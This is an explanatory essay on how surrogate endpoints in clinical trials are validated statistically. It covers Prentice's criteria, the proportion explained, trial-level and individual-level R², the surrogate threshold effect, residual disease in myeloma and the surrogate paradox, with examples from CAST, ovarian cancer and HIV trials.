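Encainide and flecainide meet the first three criteria because they suppressed premature beats and changed the death rate, and the beats predicted death. None of these criteria specifies the direction of an effect, so a drug that improves the surrogate but increases deaths can satisfy all three.

Full capture is the criterion that fails. If it held, a patient's risk of death would have depended on how many beats they had, and not on whether they took a drug or a placebo. The studies that had made cardiologists worry about the beats found that patients with more of them were more likely to die. The drugs reduced the beats, so they should also have reduced deaths, but deaths were more than twice as common on the drugs as on placebo.

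Nobody could have discovered this failure from the data available before CAST. Suppose that 4% of untreated patients with frequent beats die within a year, compared with 1% of those without, and that a drug suppresses the beats in 80% of patients. If suppression lowers a patient's risk to 1% and the drug has no other effect, the death rate falls from 4% to 1.6%. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in 5% of the people who take it, the death rate rises to about 6.5%. Heart recordings would show 80% suppression in both cases, and studies of untreated patients would also be the same because those patients never took the drug. Investigators had to count deaths in randomised groups to tell the two cases apart, and a larger pilot study or a more accurate recorder would not have helped.

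Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005) also note, in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, that when investigators measure a surrogate for a drug's benefit before the outcome, it gives no information about harms that occur after that measurement.

### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

CAST is an easy case because the true endpoint moved the wrong way. When both endpoints improve, investigators usually test full capture by adjusting for the surrogate and checking whether the treatment effect on the true endpoint is still statistically significant. A significant effect means the surrogate does not capture all of the treatment effect, but a nonsignificant one may only mean that the trial was too small to detect the uncaptured part.

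If the eye trial had included ten times as many patients in exactly the same proportions, the test statistic for the adjusted effect would have been ten times larger, and P would have fallen from 0.34 to about 0.002. The surrogate would have been no worse, but it would clearly have failed the test. A small trial is therefore more likely than a large one to "validate" a poor surrogate. Researchers still apply the test in this form. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation*, a study of multiple sclerosis, calls early relapses *a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* in its full title. One of its conditions for a valid surrogate is that the treatment effect becomes "statistically insignificant" after adjustment, although it also uses three quantitative measures.

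Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much the surrogate captures. Their measure is the proportion explained,

PE = 1 − β_S / β

where β is the treatment effect on the true endpoint and β_S is the same effect after adjustment for the surrogate. If the adjustment removes the effect entirely, PE is 1, and if it makes no difference, PE is 0. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for PE exceeded a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75. A small trial gives a wide interval, so it can no longer pass by being uninformative.

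One test of this method used a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, the drug reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths, with an effect of −0.261 in log odds. Adjusting for cholesterol at one year reduced the effect to −0.131, so the proportion explained by cholesterol (PE) was 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. Although the trial was large and expensive and the drug had worked (P = 0.03), the result was compatible with cholesterol explaining almost none of the benefit or all of it.

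Freedman and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate of PE requires a treatment effect at least four times its standard error. In the cholestyramine trial the ratio was just over two. Even if a surrogate explains the whole treatment effect, an effect of two standard errors gives only a 39% chance of showing that PE is above 0.5. With four standard errors that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that PE is above 0.75 is still only 25%. In a trial designed for 80% power, the expected effect is about 2.8 standard errors, and raising it to four takes about twice as many patients.

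A larger trial would not fix PE's other weaknesses. Cholesterol varies from day to day, so adjusting for a single reading only partly adjusts for a man's true level, and PE would come out below 1 even if cholesterol captured the whole effect. PE also depends on the scale. In the eye trial it is 0.45 on the log-odds scale but about 0.66 when calculated from differences in risk. *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained* adds that PE compares two statistical models, one with the surrogate and one without, which may not both fit the data. *Incorporating baseline covariates to validate surrogate endpoints with a constant biomarker* (2021) warns that adjusting for the surrogate can also bring in other differences between patients, because doctors measure it after treatment has begun.

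Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing PE with two measures. The relative effect, RE = β / α, is the treatment effect on the true endpoint (β) divided by the effect on the surrogate (α). Investigators could use it to convert an effect on the surrogate in a later trial into a predicted effect on the true endpoint. The adjusted association is an individual-level measure of how closely the two endpoints agree across patients who received the same treatment.

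When both endpoints are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, PE equals the adjusted correlation divided by RE. A PE of 1 could therefore come from a surrogate that predicts each patient's outcome perfectly, with a correlation of 1 and an RE of 1, or from one that predicts it poorly, with a correlation of 0.5 and an RE of 0.5. A surrogate with a correlation of 1 and an RE of 0.5 would have a PE of 2.

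### Two ovarian cancer trials

Buyse and colleagues found a PE above 1 when they analysed two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer together. The trials compared a chemotherapy combination of cyclophosphamide and cisplatin with the same combination plus adriamycin. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or killed the patient, and the true endpoint was survival time. The analysis used logarithms of both times, so an effect of 0.1 means a time about 10% longer.

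| Quantity | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on time to progression (α) | 0.228 | P = 0.013 |
| Effect on survival (β) | 0.149 | P = 0.079 |
| Effect on survival, adjusted for progression (β_S) | −0.051 | standard error 0.028 |
| Proportion explained | 1.34 | 0.73 to 1.95 |
| Relative effect | 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.95 |
| Adjusted correlation | 0.944 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

Adding adriamycin lengthened the time to progression by about 26% and survival by about 16%. But among patients with the same time to progression, survival was about 5% shorter on adriamycin. The adjusted effect is therefore negative, and PE is 1 − (−0.051 / 0.149) = 1.34. A surrogate cannot explain 134% of an effect, so PE is not a proportion.

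Across patients, each additional unit of log time to progression was associated with about 0.88 additional units of log survival. The delay in progression from Adriamycin, the third drug, therefore predicted a survival gain of 0.88 × 0.228, or 0.20. The actual gain was 0.149, so time to progression overestimated the drug's benefit. Adriamycin may have done some harm that did not affect time to progression, although the discrepancy of 0.051 is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

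When Buyse and colleagues added two smaller trials, PE rose to 1.46. The relationship between progression and survival now differed significantly between the treatments, so PE had no single interpretation. The relative effect (0.60) and the adjusted correlation (0.942) barely changed.

The correlation of 0.944 is very high and precisely estimated, but it shows only that patients whose cancer progressed later also tended to live longer. Someone testing a new drug needs the relative effect. If the drug increased log time to progression by 0.3, a relative effect of 0.65 would imply an increase of about 0.2 in log survival time. That prediction assumes that the effects on the two endpoints lie on a straight line through zero, and these data supply only one point on that line. Buyse and colleagues later fitted the line to results from many hospitals and trials.

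### Disputes over the criteria

The ovarian trials also illustrate a practical objection to Prentice's approach. The effect on survival was not significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.079), so strictly the surrogate fails the second criterion. If the effect had been significant, investigators would already have known that adriamycin prolonged survival and would not have needed a surrogate. Freedman's measure makes this problem worse because it requires an effect of four standard errors.

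Buyse and colleagues reply that the definition doesn't require significant effects. A treatment that changes neither endpoint is consistent with it, but investigators learn almost nothing about the surrogate from such a treatment. They would therefore relax the requirement for significance and estimate the relationship instead. Investigators also need outcome data only for the treatments used in validation, and can then apply the surrogate to new ones. This is a good answer if the new treatment works like the old ones. But Buyse and Molenberghs warn that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question when a new treatment has a substantially different mechanism, and that is often when investigators most want to know whether the treatment works.

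A more technical objection is that the criteria are equivalent to the definition only when both endpoints have two values. Buyse and Molenberghs showed this with an artificial trial in which the surrogate has three grades, with a 20%, 50% or 80% risk of the bad outcome. These risks are the same in both groups, so full capture holds. The treatment moves patients out of the middle grade, raising the share in the best grade from 10% to 30% and in the worst from 30% to 50%. The gains and losses cancel, so 56% of each group have the bad outcome. A test on the surrogate would find a large effect even though the treatment does not affect the true endpoint.

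Prentice foresaw this and added a restriction that excludes treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly. He thought the restriction was usually harmless, though investigators would have to justify it from what they knew of the disease. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is easier to imagine. For example, a drug might help many patients and make a few much worse, and an average of the surrogate could hide the harm. The definition can also hold by coincidence when full capture fails. Buyse and colleagues conclude that the criteria are informative but should not be strict rules.

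Begg and Leung (2000), in *On the Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Trials (with Discussion)*, rejected full capture itself. They were responding to Day and Duffy, who had proposed a trial of breast-screening schedules that would predict deaths from tumour features at diagnosis. Day and Duffy assumed full capture and calculated that the predicted deaths would give nearly three times as much information about the effect of screening as the actual deaths. Begg and Leung accepted the arithmetic but thought that a method with this result must be flawed, and that the fundamental problem was Prentice's criterion.

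Baker and colleagues showed that the extra information came from Day and Duffy assuming full capture when they predicted deaths but not when they counted them. If full capture holds, what happens to a woman after diagnosis is unrelated to her screening schedule, so ignoring it removes random variation and makes the estimate more precise. The advantage disappears if researchers make the assumption in both calculations or in neither, and if the earlier data come from a similar trial of the same size. Begg and Leung had derived similar paradoxes by another route. Baker and colleagues traced those to treating the relationship between surrogate and outcome as known exactly, when researchers have to estimate it from earlier data.

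This reply is mathematically convincing, but it leaves a serious practical problem. The threefold gain in information comes entirely from an assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, the trial's result will be precise but wrong. A cardiologist who had assumed full capture and measured only premature beats could have estimated, with narrow confidence limits, how many lives encainide was saving, when the drug was in fact increasing deaths.

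The criteria now serve mainly as a way of thinking about surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trialists, describes them as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". The idea behind the proportion explained is still used in mediation analysis, which is meant to separate the part of a treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate from the rest. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) presents mediation analysis as one of the two main approaches to validation.

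Baker and colleagues also point out that investigators can predict a treatment's effect on the outcome even when the surrogate doesn't capture all of it. To do so, they need to know how the outcome depends on the surrogate in each group, which may differ between the treated and control groups. For a new drug, nobody yet knows this relationship in the treated group, so investigators have to take it from earlier trials of other drugs.

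## Testing a surrogate across many trials

A single trial gives only one pair of treatment effects, so statisticians collect many randomised trials that measured both endpoints. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the other, and check how closely the points follow a line.

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, worked out how to fit such a line when both effects in every trial are only estimates. Their model is

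effect on T = a + b × effect on S + error

If the slope b is zero, the surrogate is useless, because its response to a treatment doesn't help predict the treatment's effect on the outcome. If the intercept a is not zero, treatments tend to change the outcome even when they don't change the surrogate, so they must be working partly through some other mechanism. The spread of the errors, τ, limits how well anyone can predict the outcome, and a perfect surrogate would have a τ of zero.

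They applied the model to 15 trials of HIV drugs. The surrogate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the true endpoint was AIDS or death. In one trial, adding didanosine to the standard drug zidovudine raised the CD4 count by 71 cells per cubic millimetre more than zidovudine alone did. Didanosine alone raised it by 41 more than zidovudine did. The hazard ratios for AIDS or death were nearly the same, at 0.63 and 0.61. Both ratios are imprecise, so one such comparison is weak evidence and the method needs many trials.

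### Two stages and two measures

Buyse and colleagues developed a version that starts from the records of individual patients. In the first stage, they estimate the treatment effects in each trial separately:

S = μ_S + αZ + ε_S

T = μ_T + βZ + ε_T

Here Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, μ is the average among the controls, and α and β are the treatment effects on S and T, as before. The ε terms are the differences between each patient's values and the averages for their treatment group. The second stage regresses the β values on the α values, with one pair from each trial.

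Two measures come out of this. Individual-level association is the squared correlation between the leftovers:

R²_indiv = σ_ST² / (σ_SS × σ_TT)

where σ_ST is the covariance of ε_S and ε_T, and σ_SS and σ_TT are their variances. It is the square of the adjusted correlation used for a single trial, except that it also allows for differences between trials. Trial-level association is the squared correlation between the treatment effects:

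R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa × d_bb)

where d_ab is the covariance of α and β across trials, and d_aa and d_bb are their variances. (A fuller version also uses the control group's average on the surrogate, but this made almost no difference in their examples.)

The first formula uses only differences between patients within a trial, and the second uses only differences between trials, so neither determines the other. In *Validation of Biomarkers as Surrogates for Clinical Endpoints*, Buyse, Vangeneugden and colleagues (2003) found that the two gave very different results in two trials of liarozole, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. The surrogate was a lasting fall of at least half in prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. Patients with such a fall had 5.5 times the odds of surviving beyond any given date (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 8.2).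 But when the researchers divided the 596 patients into 19 groups by trial and country, the effects of liarozole on PSA and on survival were almost unrelated, with a trial-level R² of 0.05.

Patients with a PSA response may have had milder disease, just as the patients who responded in CAST's run-in may have had healthier hearts. The PSA responders also had to live long enough to show a response, so anyone who died early counted as a non-responder. Some of the groups had as few as four patients, and the noise in groups that small can hide a real relationship, so the figure of 0.05 does not prove that PSA is useless.

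A surrogate could also predict treatment effects well across trials but predict individual patients' outcomes poorly. If a marker fluctuates a great deal from day to day, a single reading would say little about a patient's future. The fluctuations would average out in a trial of thousands, though, so treatment effects on the marker might still track effects on the true endpoint. Buyse and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a marker with a low individual-level R² is likely to be a good surrogate, even if its trial-level R² is 1. They take a strong link within patients as indirect evidence that the two endpoints are causally connected.

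### Ovarian cancer and macular degeneration

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on the ovarian cancer and eye disease data that had caused problems in the single-trial analyses. The ovarian cancer data covered 1,194 patients but came from only four trials, too few to fit a line, so they treated each hospital centre in the two larger trials as a small trial. The eye disease data came from a single trial, which they also divided by centre.

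| | Advanced ovarian cancer | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Time to progression | Change in vision at six months |
| True endpoint | Survival time | Change in vision at one year |
| Units in the regression | 48 centres and 2 trials | 36 centres |
| Patients per unit | 2 to 274 | 2 to 18 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Individual-level R² | 0.89 | 0.48 |

"The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments" concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival in advanced ovarian cancer, but would save little time because most patients died within a year of progression. It rejected six-month vision as a surrogate for one-year vision in macular degeneration because the trial-level and individual-level R² values were both too low.

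The rejection is clearer than the earlier results from the Prentice criteria. When the investigators reduced vision to a loss of two or three lines on the eye chart, the surrogate appeared to meet all four criteria. When they analysed the change in vision as a continuous measure, interferon had no significant effect on either endpoint and the criteria were inconclusive. The proportion explained was 0.61, with an interval from −0.19 to 1.41. The individual-level R² was much more precise, at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.05. A single trial was large enough to establish that six-month vision accounted for about half the variation in one-year vision among patients on the same treatment.

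The trial-level figures are much less reliable, because the centres were so small. Buyse and colleagues list results for six ovarian cancer centres chosen at random. Adriamycin appeared to cut the time to progression by 65% in one centre and to almost triple it in another. The same drug is unlikely to have such different effects in different hospitals, and these centres had between 10 and 40 patients each, so most of this variation must be chance.

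Chance variation of this kind can produce a high R² by itself. If the treated group in a small centre happens to include several patients with slow-growing tumours, the drug will appear both to delay progression and to prolong survival. The errors in the two effects are then correlated, and about as strongly as the two endpoints are across patients. Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, gives a formula for the result. When estimation error is equally important for both endpoints, it reduces to

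observed correlation = R_trial / (1 + κ) + ρ × κ / (1 + κ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors and κ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true effects. Suppose κ is 4 and ρ is 0.94, the correlation across patients in the ovarian trials. Even if the true effects were completely unrelated, the observed correlation would be 0.75 and the observed R² would be 0.57. With larger values of κ, the trial-level measure becomes a second measurement of the individual-level association. Burzykowski describes validation by centre as problematic.

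Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) explain in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* that one remedy is to fit both stages in a single model that allows for the estimation error. Buyse and colleagues fitted a simplified version of this model to the ovarian data and obtained a trial-level R² of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.098, compared with 0.017 for the two-stage estimate. The data are therefore compatible with an R² as low as about 0.76. Time to progression may well be an excellent surrogate in ovarian cancer, but these four trials support that conclusion much less firmly than the two-stage figures suggest.

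### Predicting the result of a new trial

The purpose of the regression is to predict a new drug's effect on the true endpoint from a trial that has measured only the surrogate. If the new trial finds an effect α₀ on the surrogate, the prediction is

predicted effect on T = β + (d_ab / d_aa) × (α₀ − α)

where α and β are now the average effects in the earlier trials. The true effect will vary around this prediction with variance d_bb × (1 − R²_trial), which is zero for a perfect surrogate. The prediction interval also has to allow for error in the fitted line and in α₀.

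Buyse and colleagues used data from the centres in the two larger ovarian trials to predict the results of the two smaller ones. In the trial with 274 patients, adriamycin had lengthened log time to progression by 0.25. The predicted gain in log survival time was 0.17, close to the actual gain of 0.14. But the standard error of the prediction was 0.13, so the 95% interval ran from survival about 8% shorter to about 53% longer. They published eight such predictions, for two trials and six centres. Although the trial-level R² was 0.94, none of the predictions differed significantly from zero, so none was enough to establish a survival benefit.

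Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure of the same name, defined as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. Buyse, in *Validation of surrogate endpoints using meta-analyses of individual patient data*, words the condition as predicting a *significant* effect. In practice, this means the whole prediction interval must lie on the side of benefit.

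An invented example shows how to calculate it. Suppose earlier cancer trials give the line

log hazard ratio for survival = 0.6 × log hazard ratio for progression

and that true effects scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% prediction interval then extends 1.96 × 0.10, or 0.196, on either side of the line. For its upper end to lie below zero, where the hazard ratio is 1, the drug must satisfy

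0.6 × log hazard ratio for progression + 0.196 < 0

so the log hazard ratio for progression must be below −0.327, and the hazard ratio itself must be below 0.72. The next table applies the same line to three drugs.

| Hazard ratio for progression | Predicted hazard ratio for survival | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.06 |
| 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.90 |

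A drug that reduces the rate of progression by 20% would probably prolong life, but we could not establish that from the surrogate alone. If drugs for this cancer rarely reduce progression by more than 28%, the surrogate has little practical use, even if its R² is high.

The example treats the line as known exactly and assumes that it passes through zero, that the scatter is the same for weak and strong drugs, and that the new trial measures the effect on progression without error. Daniels and Hughes remove the last assumption by adding the squared standard error of the new effect, multiplied by the squared slope, to the variance of the prediction. A trial with about 400 progressions or deaths would have a standard error of about 0.10. The combined standard deviation is then √(0.10² + 0.6² × 0.10²), or 0.117, and the threshold falls from 0.72 to 0.68. Allowing for uncertainty in the line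 would lower the threshold further.

### Why R² is hard to interpret

Burzykowski and Buyse introduced the threshold because they found trial-level R² difficult to interpret. Burzykowski's data on advanced colorectal cancer illustrate the difficulty. Ten trials with 3,089 patients compared chemotherapy regimens containing fluorouracil, and R² between the effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.93. The effects were modest in nine of the trials, but in the tenth, which had only 148 patients, the hazard ratio was 0.25 for progression and 0.30 for death.

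Without that one small trial, R² for the other nine is 0.55. The surrogate still predicts those nine about as well as before, because their typical distance from the fitted line is about 0.10 on the log scale whether or not the line includes the tenth trial. R² compares this scatter with the total spread of the effects, which a single extreme trial greatly increases. The threshold effect depends on the scatter itself and on the slope, which are what someone needs to make a prediction. The tenth trial still affects it, however, because the slope falls from 0.82 to 0.57 when that trial is left out.

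R² may therefore be high only because the trials had very different results, or low because their results were similar. A plot of the trials shows whether this is the case, and an R² published without one warrants caution.

### Choices that change the answer

The number of trials matters most. *Metrics to find a surrogate endpoint of OS in metastatic oncology trials* (2021) simulated cancer trials and found that trial-level R² varied more between sets of 5 trials than between sets of 15. With few trials, the full model may also fail to fit. When Buyse and colleagues simulated small trials whose effects differed little from one another, their software failed to fit the model in 56% of attempts with 10 trials and 2% with 50. Researchers are therefore tempted to split trials into centres, which produces more data points but makes each one noisier.

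Estimation error can also make a good surrogate look weaker than it is. If the errors in the estimated effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint are only weakly correlated, they scatter the trials around the regression line and lower R². In the ten colorectal trials, adjusting for estimation error raised R² from 0.93 to 0.98. The adjustment is worth making whether it raises or lowers R², but it becomes unreliable when the errors are larger than the true differences between trials.

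Researchers must also decide which treatment counts as the new one in each trial. The choice is obvious when a drug is compared with a placebo, but arbitrary when two established drugs are compared. Swapping the two drugs reverses the sign of both effects, which changes the fit unless the line passes through zero, in which case the point moves to the opposite end of the same line. Molenberghs and colleagues advise keeping the order logically consistent, for example by always subtracting the result for a common standard treatment.

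A more serious limitation is that the trials may cover too few kinds of drug. Thirteen of the 15 HIV trials that Daniels and Hughes analysed tested a single class, the nucleoside analogues. All 50 units in the ovarian cancer analysis compared the same two regimens, so the regression described how one drug's effect varied from place to place. Applying that regression to a drug with a different mechanism takes what Buyse and colleagues call a "leap of faith", which rests mainly on biology. Evidence from several drug classes makes the prediction more reliable, because a relationship that has held across different mechanisms is more likely to hold for a new one.

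Finally, researchers choose their own cut-off for R² because the FDA has not published one, according to Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*. Many surrogates have no measure of association to compare with a cut-off. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) found one for only 6 of 37 surrogates in selected cancer appraisals by NICE, which decides which drugs the health service in England should fund.

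The international group i2TEAMM set its own cut-offs for a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It calculated trial-level R² in two ways. For full validation, at least one value had to exceed 0.8, neither could fall below 0.7, and the lower 95% confidence limit had to exceed 0.6. The surrogate and the outcome also had to be associated across patients, with an odds ratio above 3 and a lower confidence limit above 1.

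The lower limit of 0.6 is hard to meet with few trials. By the usual approximation for a correlation, an estimated R² of exactly 0.8 would need about 26 trials to meet it. With 11 trials, the estimate would have to be at least about 0.88.

A surrogate could qualify as reasonably likely to predict benefit by meeting a slightly weaker trial-level standard, with a lower limit of 0.5, or by having an odds ratio estimated above 3 and significantly above 1. The second route requires no evidence that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome.

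### Residual disease in myeloma

i2TEAMM presented minimal residual disease (MRD), the cancer cells that remain after treatment, as a surrogate. Doctors call a patient MRD-negative if a sensitive test of the bone marrow finds fewer cancer cells than a set limit, typically one in 100,000 cells. The result is available long before most patients relapse. On 12 April 2024, an FDA advisory committee considered analyses by i2TEAMM and by the University of Miami. Ge and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the FDA accepts MRD in myeloma as a basis for accelerated approval, though it had not been fully validated as a surrogate.

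Ge and colleagues analyzed 11 trials, including results that appeared as late as 2025. The true endpoint was progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate for overall survival. They did not have patients' records, so they reconstructed the data from published survival curves.

In nine of the trials, the treatment significantly increased the share of MRD-negative patients, and in all nine the hazard ratio for progression or death was below 1, ranging from 0.37 to 0.69. In a tenth, CLARION, the treatment had no significant effect on MRD and no clear effect on progression. The effects on MRD and progression differed only in TOURMALINE-MM3, where the treatment reduced progression or death by 29% without a significant effect on MRD. None of the trials resembled CAST, in which the drugs improved the surrogate but increased deaths.

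MRD predicted the size of the benefit less well. Trial-level R² was 0.68 or 0.69 by i2TEAMM's two methods, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.89, so MRD failed the trial-level test for either grade. A third method, which weighted the same 11 trials differently, gave 0.998. That method had performed worst in simulations, but someone who reported only its result could have called MRD a nearly perfect surrogate. MRD may predict better than the two lower values suggest, because the trials had similar results and R² is usually low when effects vary little.

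At the level of individual patients, the odds ratio was 4.37, with an interval from 3.78 to 4.96. Under i2TEAMM's rules, this association alone qualifies MRD as reasonably likely to predict benefit.

Simulations in the same paper raise doubts about that route. Ge and colleagues generated thousands of sets of trials with known true associations, then applied i2TEAMM's rules to them.

| True trial-level R² | True odds ratio across patients | Passed as fully validated | Passed as reasonably likely |
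|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 5.6% | 98.8% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 26.1% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 7 | 74.5% | 100% |

The marker in the first row did not predict individual patients' outcomes and only weakly predicted treatment effects, yet it qualified as "reasonably likely" almost every time. This happened because the method estimated an average odds ratio of about 5.6 when the true value was 1. The overestimate may partly come from the same bias that affects PSA, since patients who live longer have more chance to record a good result.

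The stricter grade passed about a quarter of the mediocre markers and failed about a quarter of the excellent ones. Estimates of R² tended towards the middle of the range. The average estimate was about 0.39 when the true value was 0.30, and about 0.70 when the true value was 0.95.

When Ge and colleagues simulated trials resembling the myeloma trials, with a true odds ratio of 4, the average estimate was 13. If the observed odds ratio of 4.37 is inflated by the same factor, the true value would be only a little above 1. The simulation may exaggerate the bias, but the odds ratio is not strong evidence by itself. The better argument for MRD is that in nine trials where drugs increased the share of MRD-negative patients, progression or death was also less common. This is a reasonable basis for accelerated approval but a weak one for skipping a confirmatory trial.

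### Surrogates learned from several measurements

All the methods so far test a marker that someone has already chosen. Researchers can also combine several early measurements into one surrogate, using data from people whose final outcomes they know. The best-known version is the surrogate index, which Susan Athey and three co-authors published in 2025. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues explain how it works in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026).

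Researchers start with past data that include people's characteristics before treatment (X), their early measurements afterwards (S) and their final outcome (T). They fit a model that predicts the outcome from the other two:

h(x, s) = average of T among people with X = x and S = s

Researchers use past data to fit a model that predicts outcomes from early measurements. In the new trial, they collect the same measurements and use the model to predict each participant's outcome. The estimated treatment effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average in the control group. The past data don't have to come from trials of the new treatment, or even from randomised trials.

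This convenience depends on two strong assumptions, both of which would have failed for encainide. The first is that the early measurements and the person's characteristics together satisfy Prentice's condition of full capture, which several measurements are more likely to do than one. The second is that the early measurements have the same relationship to the outcome in the new trial as in the past data.

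Margueritte and colleagues also consider the index unsuitable as the endpoint of a clinical trial. Its formula includes pre-treatment characteristics, which the treatment cannot have changed and which someone could use to manipulate the result. Regulators would also want an interpretable formula that researchers fix before the trial begins. Margueritte and colleagues instead propose a function f(S) of the early measurements alone.

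The simplest way to find such a function is to regress the outcome on the early measurements, but this can mislead. If children from poorer families have lower scores both early and later, the regression will give weight to that association even if a treatment cannot change it. Matching the average treatment effect is no better, because any single measurement that the treatment shifts will match it exactly once multiplied by the right number. A relative effect calculated from one trial has the same weakness.

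Margueritte and colleagues instead look for a function that matches the treatment effect among people with each set of characteristics, by minimising

average over X of (effect on T given X − effect on f(S) given X)²

Their most successful method first models how each person's early measurements would turn out with and without treatment. It then draws simulated measurements from that model and chooses the function of those measurements whose treatment effects are closest to the predicted effects on the outcome. In one set of simulations, where background characteristics influenced both the early measurements and the outcome, the true average effect was 5.67. An ordinary linear regression missed it by 1.22 on average, while the new method missed it by 0.40.

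They also tested the methods on the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of early support for premature babies with low birth weight. The true endpoint was IQ at 36 months, and the surrogates combined measures of development from the first 24 months. They used 70% of the children to learn each surrogate and the other 30% to test it. In the test group, the programme raised IQ by 6.47 points.

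| Surrogate | Estimated effect on IQ (95% interval) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single measurement, linear model | 6.11 (2.20 to 10.34) | 1.78 |
| Surrogate index, linear model | 4.79 (−0.06 to 9.59) | 2.32 |
| Surrogate index, tree model | 6.27 (2.15 to 10.35) | 1.70 |
| New method, linear model | 5.49 (2.75 to 8.03) | 1.35 |

All the methods estimated a benefit a year before anyone could measure the final outcome. The new method had the smallest average error, but the intervals for the errors overlap almost completely, so the data do not establish that it is better than a single well-chosen measurement. The test was also easy, because the children in both groups came from the same trial and received the same programme. A harder test would be to learn the surrogate from several kinds of early support and then use it to predict the effect of another kind.

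## How a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome

Two treatments can change a surrogate by the same amount and have opposite effects on patients. A line fitted to past trials does not explain why, because it does not show what causes what. Fleming and DeMets diagrammed the possible causal relationships, using arrows to link the disease, the treatment, the surrogate and the true endpoint.

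### Four causal routes to failure

In Fleming and DeMets's ideal case, the disease affects the true endpoint only through the surrogate, and the treatment acts only on that pathway. Even then, a surrogate can mislead about the size of a benefit. Noisy measurements can hide part of it, and a real change in the surrogate may be too small or too brief to alter the outcome. In 1996 they were concerned about the new protease inhibitors for HIV, which greatly reduced the virus in the blood, but only for a short time.

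Their other four diagrams show how a surrogate can fail. In the first, the disease affects the surrogate and the outcome separately, and the surrogate has no effect on the outcome, so changing it does nothing for the patient. Fleming gave an example in a lecture summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Pregnant women with HIV who have high CD4 counts are much less likely to infect their babies, but raising the count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission.

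A disease may also cause the outcome through several paths, only one of which passes through the surrogate. In the second diagram, the treatment acts on that path and does not affect the others, so the surrogate exaggerates the benefit. Fleming's lecture discussed vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers were interested in measuring instead whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. But the bacteria can also live on the skin, and a drug that cleared only the gut would not remove that source of infection.

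In the third diagram, the treatment acts only on paths that bypass the surrogate. The surrogate barely changes, so investigators may make the opposite error and discard a useful drug. This nearly happened with interferon-gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, a childhood immune disorder. The drug prevented most serious infections but had no detectable effect on the planned surrogate.

In the last diagram, an arrow runs directly from the treatment to the outcome, representing a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Encainide and flecainide probably killed patients this way. Fleming and DeMets considered such unintended actions the most plausible explanation for most failures. They also considered them the hardest to guard against, because investigators often do not anticipate or recognise them.

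They offered this as a judgement and admitted that, even in retrospect, they could only speculate about the causes of each failure. But only the last of the four routes can easily explain a drug that improves the surrogate and leaves patients worse off than a placebo would. In the first, the treatment changes something that does not affect the outcome. In the second, it still removes part of the risk, and in the third, the surrogate does not improve.

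### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named and defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, used a looser definition, which requires only that a better surrogate be associated with a better outcome. He showed that the paradox can occur only if at least one of these conditions holds: the treatment harms the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome share a common cause, or the people whose surrogate the treatment changes are not the same people whose outcome the surrogate affects.

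A direct effect is an effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogate, as in the last of Fleming and DeMets's diagrams. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that the consequences of a harmful direct effect depend largely on whether the harm grows with the benefit. Suppose that a type of cancer drug prevents 3 deaths for every 10 patients whose marker it improves. If every drug of this type also kills 2 of every 100 patients treated, one that improves the marker in 30 of them saves 7 lives on balance, and one that improves it in only 5 does slightly more harm than good. Larger effects on the marker still predict better results. If the drugs instead kill 3 patients for every 10 whose marker they improve, none saves lives on balance, however well it works on the marker.

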